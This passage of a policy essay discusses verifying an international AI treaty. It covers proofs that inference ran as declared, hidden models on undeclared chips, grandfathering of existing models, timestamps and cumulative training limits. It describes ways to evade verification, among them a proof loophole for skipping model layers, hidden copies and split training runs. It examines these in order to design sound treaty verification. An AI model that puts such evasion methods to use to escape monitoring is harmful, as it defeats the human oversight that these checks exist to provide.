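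*Seal, Then Sample* covers models with up to 70 billion weights, but its proofs concern a standardised rerun and are not evidence that the original run took place. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a loophole in simpler proofs that would let an operator skip half of a model's layers and enter zeros in their place. This would free 38% of the computing for other uses, but a check on each block of the model separately would put the error at about 0.01%. In measurements on a model with only 0.6 billion weights, a stricter way of counting errors caught the full 38%.

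*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes rerunning parts of a calculation inside a protected area of a processor, so that customers can check a company's work without seeing its model. This is less suitable for a treaty because governments would have to trust the company that made the processor, and probably that company's government too.

Simpler measurements, such as the power readings that Kimpson and colleagues studied, don't identify the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks inspectors can already verify, or soon could, how much computing goes to training models and how much to running them. But these totals don't show whether the models were registered.

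### How ready the methods are

| Method | Most advanced test so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical rerun | Models with up to 30 billion weights | Has to tolerate some mismatches |
| Exact rerun | A model with 4 billion weights | Needs detailed records, and the software is slow |
| Cryptographic proof | Models with up to 70 billion weights | Takes far more computing than the original run |
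| Memory wipe | H200 chips, with estimates for a newer system | Disks can take a day |
| Proof of memory | No robust demonstration | Depends on accurate estimates of memory use |
| The complete system | A draft design | Nobody has built it |

Researchers disagree about how long the remaining work would take. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says reruns and proof of memory would probably be practical with a year's preparation, but memory wipes may not be. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects that, with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. A treaty taking effect in 2027 would therefore probably have to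 start without most of this equipment.

### Privacy and trade secrets

An operator would have to let a rival's computers process its weights and its customers' conversations. Cankaya's design keeps this data inside the data centre. Glass splitters in the optical fibre give the operator a copy of everything the rival's computers try to send out, and the operator can recalculate each message to check that it contains nothing extra.

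This is safer than relying on a chip that both sides trust. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival governments would both accept, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple devices. But a rival's computer could still leak one bit of information by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so the parties would have to limit the number of faults they accept. The audit room could be as small as three racks, so it would be practical to guard it much more closely than the rest of the data centre.

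A rule about registered models is also less intrusive than a rule about how people use them, because the audit computers need to report only whether an output matches, not what the conversation was about.

Companies may want some of this security anyway. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that protect models from the most capable foreign governments, with strict internal divisions and one-way data links. It says companies could build them now with proven technology. Such a building would also make it harder for staff to take out an unlisted copy.

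Another objection is that governments would end up monitoring everyone's computers. This came up in the debate over the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the plan mainly regulates specialised chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, so it would not affect phones and laptops. That answers the objection for now, but this reply would weaken if ordinary computers could one day run powerful models.

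### Chips outside the system

A party could run a hidden model on chips that inspectors don't know about. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that a developer might keep 5% of its computing in secret data centres. It notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden weapons had a median error of 15%. *Additional Research for Plan A*, a follow-up to *AI 2040*, also acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about secret projects.

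The number of hidden chips limits what a party can do with a hidden model. Alder needs about 2 × 10¹² operations to generate each fragment of text. An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed, a reasonable assumption for this work, could generate about 50 fragments a second, roughly enough for one busy AI agent. A party that hid 5% of its million H100s could therefore run about 50,000 agents in secret. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each fragment, so the same chips could run more agents.

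Running a single copy takes far less. The table shows the minimum number of chips needed to hold Alder's weights. In practice, a copy would need somewhat more, to leave memory for the text it was processing.

| Bits per weight | Memory | H100s (80 GB each) | B100s (192 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 25 | 11 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 7 | 3 |

Twenty-five H100s cost about $1 million, which many companies and universities could afford. An ordinary server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the four-bit version, though compression can make a model less accurate.

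A treaty could require registration of every cluster above a certain size, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends thresholds for both memory and computing power. The memory threshold limits the size of the model an unregistered cluster can hold, and the computing threshold limits how many users or agents it can serve. With a one-terabyte memory threshold, Alder would fit in an unregistered cluster only if the party compressed it to fewer than eight bits per weight. Lowering the threshold to a quarter of a terabyte would cover the four-bit version too, but anyone with four H100s would also have to register.

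Thresholds work less well against running a model than against training one. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, which is difficult when they are far apart. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres because distributed training is improving. Copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data with each other, so a party could run 100 copies of Alder at 100 separate sites, with no more than a few dozen chips at each.

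A fixed threshold also weakens over time. Counting chips is the worst choice, since a B100 holds more than twice as much memory as an H100. Counting memory is better, but developers keep getting the same ability from smaller models. The parties would have to lower the threshold regularly, and each reduction would add small owners to inspect.

How much this matters depends on what a party wants the model for. Replacing thousands of programmers or running a large propaganda campaign takes many copies working for a long time. But one copy might be enough to help a small team design a weapon or find a serious flaw in widely used software.

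### How a hidden model's value changes over time

A hidden model is most valuable while it is better than anything other parties can use. If it starts *L* months ahead and permitted models improve at a fraction *g* of the earlier pace, they catch up after *L*/*g* months. The table assumes a six-month lead, which is realistic because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it.

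| Pace of permitted progress | Time until permitted models catch up |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 6 months |
| Half | 1 year |
| One-tenth | 5 years |
| Complete freeze | Never |

If a treaty required only safety tests and new models kept appearing, a hidden model would soon be outdated, and an incomplete first list would do limited damage. Under a freeze on development, the hidden model would keep its lead for as long as the freeze lasted. It might become more useful, because better chips would make it cheaper to run and engineers could give it better tools or more time to work on each problem. If the treaty collapsed, the model's owner could also resume development from a more advanced starting point than anyone else.

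A long freeze gives other governments more time to find a secret model and prepare for its abilities, but they can prepare much better for abilities they have seen. If there were a 5% chance each year that a whistleblower or a mistake would reveal the model, the chance over ten years would be about 40%. The owner would still have about a 60% chance of keeping the secret and the lead for the decade.

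## How could a treaty treat models that already exist?

How a treaty treats existing models will affect how honestly parties declare them at the start. A party has little reason to hide a model it can declare and keep using, but a strong reason to hide one the treaty would make it delete. Lawyers call it grandfathering when rules treat things from before a certain date more leniently than new ones.

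A treaty could exempt existing models or allow only those their owners register. It could let people use existing models but limit further training, or require each model to pass safety tests by a deadline. The strictest treaty would require owners to delete their existing models.

| Rule for old models | What inspectors must check | What a party gains by hiding one | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
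| Exempt them | That a model really is old | Secrecy | Nothing |
| Allow them once registered | That models in use are on the list | Secrecy | The right to use the model openly |
| Allow use, limit further training | How much training each model has had since | A model it can secretly train further | The right to use the model openly |
| Require tests by a deadline | That the tests were honest and used the right file | A model that never has to pass | The right to use the model openly |
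| Require deletion | That no copy is left | A model that everyone else has given up | Nothing |

Exempting existing models is the simplest rule and needs no list, but without a list inspectors would struggle to tell old models from new ones. Requiring existing models to be registered removes this problem, because having an unlisted model breaks the treaty whatever the model's age.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what the parties already have. It is also a precedent for deletion, because it listed by name the ships that each navy had to scrap. But a navy no longer had a battleship once it was scrapped, whereas a party could erase a thousand copies of a model in front of inspectors and keep one. That party would get credit for disarming and still have a model that its rivals no longer had.

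Suppose open use of a model is worth 100 to its owner, in any units. Secret use is worth 30, because the owner can run it only on a few hidden chips. There is a 5% chance that somebody discovers the secret, in which case the owner loses the model and pays a penalty *F*. Hiding the model is then worth

0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × *F*.

If registration leaves the owner with a model worth 90, declaring it is better than hiding it even without a penalty. If the treaty requires deletion, the owner gets nothing by declaring the model, so declaring is better only if *F* exceeds 570, nearly six times what the model was worth in open use. The same calculation applies to a model that would fail a compulsory test, so a testing rule gives owners the most reason to hide the models that governments most want to test.

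These numbers are invented, and they leave out the case where an owner declares a model and also hides a copy. The hidden copy would add little under a registration rule, since the owner can already use the model openly, but under a deletion rule it would be the only copy left.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using old models but limits further training. A developer may use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, but only 10²³ FLOP for a post-training run. Post-training usually means the training that follows a model's first large run, but here it includes any training of a model created before the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors must approve any run above 10²² FLOP in advance.

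For the hypothetical Alder, 10²³ FLOP is 0.05% of the original training compute, or enough to train it on about 17 billion more fragments of text. With that much compute, its owner could adapt it for a particular job or remove its safety training, but probably not turn it into the next frontier model.

Scher and colleagues chose this rule because nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. They estimate that 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and expect many such models to be openly available. Governments can't stop people from using published models, but they can stop large modifications, which need many chips. This is a good reason to tolerate published models, but it doesn't explain why the draft is equally lenient towards models that only one company holds, which governments could restrict more easily.

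The draft also relies on an August 2025 judgement that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use alone to bring superintelligence much closer. As Scher acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty can ban large training runs and leave other uses alone only if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Otherwise, it has to set different limits. The parties would therefore have to make that judgement again when their treaty took effect, and they could hardly do so without knowing what models each of them held.

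Yet none of the draft's fifteen articles requires a list of existing models. Within 120 days, each party must submit a register of its chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. The agreement's technical body may require tests only of models that come from training declared under the agreement. It could therefore require tests of a new model trained with 10²³ FLOP, but not of an old one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that nobody had trained since.

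The closest thing to an inventory is in an appendix that describes a hypothetical path to the full agreement, without recommending it. At an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their "high-consequence AI systems", covering each system's purpose, abilities, hardware and data centres, but not its weights or algorithms. Other countries could voluntarily report how many large models they had.

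*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same definition of post-training, the same two limits, and the same 120 days for an inventory of chips.

Leaving out a list of models makes some sense if chip monitoring works, because nobody could then train a large new model unnoticed. But monitoring would start in stages. Under the November draft, it would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth. In those ten days, a cluster of just under 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation could perform 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the limit for a new model. Its owner could claim that a model trained in that time was finished before the agreement began. If a list were due on the first day, the owner could not make that claim about an unlisted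 model.

Training runs under way when the agreement takes effect need their own rule. If a half-trained model counts as created before the agreement, its developer may use only another 10²³ FLOP on it in one run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would use that up in 42 minutes, so in practice the run would have to stop.

### The European Union's transition rule

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but *Article 111* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment did not change the 2027 deadline.

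The same article sets different rules for other kinds of old AI. Most older "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some software for hiring and policing, are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. Those intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The 2026 amendment also gave older systems that generate text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

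The European Commission says developers of old general-purpose models need not retrain a model, or make it unlearn something, if they can't undo what they did in the past, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. But they must disclose and justify each such gap. A treaty could use the same rule for its first list of models. A company that knew it had lost track of three checkpoints could say so, and inspectors would know where to look.

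The EU's rule also depends on when a modified model counts as a new one. A company that uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says these duties cover only the modification. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models in the Act's highest risk category and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

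Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that no such threshold applies to the original developer. The European Commission says that the 2027 deadline covers an old model throughout its life. A company that released a model in July 2025 could therefore have kept improving it for two years under that deadline. It would lose that advantage if it did another large pre-training run, but the Commission gives no figure for how much further training is too much. Its guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could take a stricter view.

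A company that modifies another company's old model might get no extra time to comply. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that the 2027 deadline applies if both the original and the modified version were on the market before 2 August 2025, and that neither gets it if both came later. A company that heavily modified an old model after that date would presumably have to comply at once, because it would be placing a new model on the market.

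European regulators can usually tell old models from new ones because selling a model is a public act. A model finished in July 2025 that first went on sale in September counts as new. The European Commission expected companies with powerful models in this position, or still in training, to notify it within two weeks of the rules taking effect. A treaty that covers models in storage can't use the date of sale, so its inspectors would need other evidence of a model's age.

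### Where earlier treaties drew the line

The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries met this condition. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after that date, on 1 July 1968, so no government could qualify by testing a bomb after seeing the final text. A government would also find it hard to backdate a test, because other countries can detect nuclear explosions.

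The early date caused a lasting political problem. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and could have joined only as a state without nuclear weapons. It has never joined, and calls the treaty discriminatory. An AI treaty would face the same complaint, since the country ahead on the chosen date would have the best old models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. China might accept that gap in a treaty that let both sides keep developing, but a freeze could make it permanent.

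A similar dispute has helped block a treaty that would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, agreed to start talks but left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production alone would preserve India's advantage. The United States, Russia and other nuclear powers want to exclude existing stocks. By 2025 the conference had not produced a treaty.

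If such a treaty left old stocks out, its inspectors would still need to tell new material from old. They could date plutonium by measuring the americium that has built up in it, as the IAEA did in North Korea. Model weights don't age in any way that inspectors could measure, and a file's date is easy to change. A model's knowledge is a partial clue to when it was trained. If it can describe events in May 2030, somebody trained it after they happened. But a new model trained only on old text would lack that knowledge, and someone could add it to an old model through further training.

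Under the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, known as CITES, owners can profit from an early date. A government can certify that an owner acquired a specimen before the convention applied to that species, and the specimen can then cross borders without the usual permits. For African elephant ivory, the cutoff is 26 February 1976. The EU has also been more lenient towards carved ivory from before 1947.

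These exceptions gave traders a reason to pass new ivory off as old. In 2018 the campaign group Avaaz bought 109 pieces of ivory in ten European countries, and a laboratory at Oxford dated them. About three-quarters of the pieces dated from after 1947, and about a fifth came from elephants killed after the international trade ban took effect in 1990. This was a small sample collected by campaigners, so it doesn't show how common the fraud is. The laboratory could date the ivory because nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s raised the level of radioactive carbon in the air, and so in elephants' food and tusks.

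A trader can also reuse a genuine certificate for a different tusk of about the same size. Hashes would prevent this for AI models, because each hash matches only one file. But while a laboratory can date a tusk without the owner's help, a file's age can be shown only if its owner created evidence of it when the file was made.

### The rush before the deadline

If a treaty is lenient towards old models, developers will want to have as many as possible before it takes effect. Finke describes a similar problem at the end of an agreement, when developers who expect the limits to expire could spend the last months preparing to grow. They would have at least as much reason to hurry before the start date, because a model finished after that date might be illegal for years.

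A year between signature and entry into force would be long enough to build a data centre and then train a model in it. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, which would leave eight for training. Developers could do even more training on chips they already have. Half of the estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 40% utilisation, could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, or some fifty times the compute used to train Alder. The treaty could therefore prompt developers to do the training it was meant to prevent, with less time for safety tests.

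Spies and company staff would also have a reason to copy models before the cutoff date. A simple exemption for older models wouldn't excuse the theft, but the holder could claim that the model was old enough to qualify.

The parties could avoid the rush by choosing an earlier cut-off date, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. If talks began in January 2028 and the treaty took effect in July 2029, only models from before January 2028 would count as old. Models trained between those dates would have to meet the rules for new models. Developers might still hurry in the hope that the talks would fail, but they would know that hurrying would bring them no advantage under the treaty.

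Companies would object that they had spent billions of dollars on models that were legal when they trained them. A party that was catching up would also want a later date and might delay the talks to get one. The parties could meet some of these objections by letting owners store the models from this period under seal until the treaty allowed their use.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides weaker protection. It requires a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat the treaty's purpose before it takes effect. A rush to train huge models might break that rule, but the wording is vague and nobody would be inspecting yet. The signatories could add a specific promise not to start any training run above an agreed size, and support it with early counts of chips.

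### Proving that a model is old

A party that wants credit for an old model could prove the model's age with a trusted timestamp. It would calculate the hash of the weights file and send only the hash to an independent service, so the service would never see the model. The service would add the date and time and sign the result with a secret digital key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key.

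A dishonest timestamping service could sign a false date, so rival governments should not rely on just one. The governments and a neutral country could each sign the same hash, or the governments could publish it somewhere nobody could alter afterwards. In 1995 an American company, Surety, began printing a weekly hash in *The New York Times* that covered its customers' documents. To backdate a document, a forger would have had to change copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. A government could protect its whole list of models in the same way, because a single root hash can cover thousands of entries without revealing them.

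A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date, but that is enough for a grandfathering rule. The treaty could say that any model without a timestamp from before the cut-off counts as new. A party then could not pass off a later model as an old one, because it can't produce a file to match a hash it has already deposited. The rule would also make an undeclared old model less valuable, since its owner could never openly use it as an old model.

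A developer could still prepare for the treaty by depositing hashes of hundreds of half-trained checkpoints, so that each would count as an old model. The treaty should therefore group files by training run, and inspectors should check that a sample of the files work. Inspectors would also need to recognise altered copies. If an owner compresses a registered model, its hash changes, but inspectors can compare the weights to trace where it came from.

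An early cut-off makes timestamps harder to use. If governments agree in 2029 on a date in January 2028, developers can no longer deposit a hash for that date. Some could show that they had released a model publicly by then or that a cloud company had stored it, but others would have only their own records. Developers could solve this by starting now to deposit a root hash of all their models every month. A later treaty could then use any of those dates as its cut-off. The deposits would cost very little, and developers would not have to reveal what they had.

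Monthly deposits would discourage developers from leaving out any model they might later want to use openly, and most developers would not know in advance which models those were. The deposits would not, however, reveal a model that a developer chose to leave out.

### Small changes that add up

Repeated post-training could gradually turn a registered old model into a new one. The November draft limits each post-training run to 10²³ FLOP but doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. If they don't, a developer could carry out ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP and put nine times the limit into one model. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but the draft sets no total for them to enforce.

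Smaller runs would not need approval. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that can stay outside monitoring, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. Fifty runs just under that size would fit into a year and total about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the limit for a single post-training run. Alder is too large to train on such a cluster, but a model with 50 billion weights would fit.

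The EU's one-third test could have a similar gap. Suppose a company modifies Alder using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under a third of the original amount. Three more companies then do the same in turn, each starting from the previous company's version. If each counts only its own work, none crosses the threshold, although the four together have used more compute than Alder's original training.

A cumulative limit would close these gaps. The register would record how much training each old model had received since the cut-off, and the total would carry over to every later version. If the limit were 10²³ FLOP and a developer had already used 7 × 10²² on a model, its next run on any later version could use at most 3 × 10²².

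The treaty would also need a rule for combining models. Alder's family has 68 different files. If each had its own allowance of 10²³ FLOP, the company could spend 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training them separately and then merge some of the results into one model by averaging their weights. Sharing one allowance across the family would prevent this. The European Commission already applies a similar principle by counting the compute used to train each part of a merged model toward the EU's compute threshold.

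Inspectors would need computing records to enforce any of these limits. A hash shows that a file has changed, and a comparison of weights shows that two files are related, but neither shows how many operations it took to produce one from the other.

An old model's abilities could improve even if the treaty were perfectly enforced. The draft's list of restricted training methods leaves out anything that doesn't change the weights, such as better prompts, and Scher and colleagues note that a new prompting method could make an old model do much better on an important test. The parties could retest registered models every year and tighten the rules for any that had become dangerous. The risk of tighter rules would give owners another reason to hide their best models, so the parties should probably retest only a few of the strongest.

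### Should late corrections go unpunished?

Strict rules for unlisted models will penalize some honest mistakes. A company may find a forgotten checkpoint on an old backup a month after the deadline. If reporting it brings a heavy penalty, an engineer may delete the file and say nothing, and inspectors will lose the chance to learn what else the company overlooked. A treaty could therefore include an amnesty period in which parties may correct the list without punishment.

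The EU did something similar when its rules for general-purpose models began to apply. The European Commission could not impose fines for the first year. It said that during that year it would treat developers who had signed its code of practice, but not yet carried out all of it, as acting in good faith. Governments collecting information from companies for the first time would probably need such a period too, because they would still be learning what to ask.

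An amnesty would also help people who wanted to tell the truth. An official who had left a model off the list under orders could argue for adding it while doing so carried no penalty. A government could say it had found the model in a review, even if everyone suspected it had known all along. The other parties might dislike the pretence, but they would have a more complete list.

The main objection to an amnesty is that it makes it safe to lie at first. A party could leave out its best model, watch how well the inspectors searched, and correct the list on the last day only if they seemed likely to find it. Syria amended its chemical weapons declaration 17 times in less than eight years, and inspectors still didn't know the truth. If a party could make unlimited corrections without penalty, it could admit only what others had already discovered.

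An amnesty can also turn illegal goods into legal ones. In 1986 CITES introduced ivory controls that let countries register existing stockpiles. Traders registered roughly 300 tonnes in Singapore and 90 tonnes in Burundi, which had almost no elephants. Much of this ivory came from poaching. Registration made it legal to sell, so the people who had broken the rules made large profits. Poaching continued, and in 1989 the parties agreed to ban the international ivory trade.

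For AI models, a treaty could reduce this risk by not penalizing a party that reports a model late, but treating the model as new unless independent evidence shows that it existed before the cut-off. A cloud company's storage records or an outside evaluator's dated test results might be enough. Without this requirement, a party could train a model after the treaty began and then claim that it was an old one it had forgotten to declare.

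The November draft has a similar rule for training runs. A party that discovers a run above the limits must report it and stop it, and the run may resume only with approval. This is fair to an honest party, but a party that had deliberately hidden a model would have less reason to report it, because it might lose the use of the model. Letting the party keep the model would lead more parties to confess, but would also reward hiding models. The ivory stockpiles suggest that this reward can be large, so the stricter rule seems better.

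A single reporting period of about six months would give companies time to search their storage. A party should lose the protection for a model as soon as inspectors ask about it, so that it can't safely wait to see what they find. The party would have a reason to report early because it wouldn't know which model inspectors would ask about next.

After the six months, penalties should still be lower for a party that comes forward than for one that gets caught. Syria's new government opened the old government's chemical weapons files to inspectors eleven years after the first declaration. A future government that inherits a hidden model should be able to disclose it without taking the full punishment for an earlier government's decision.
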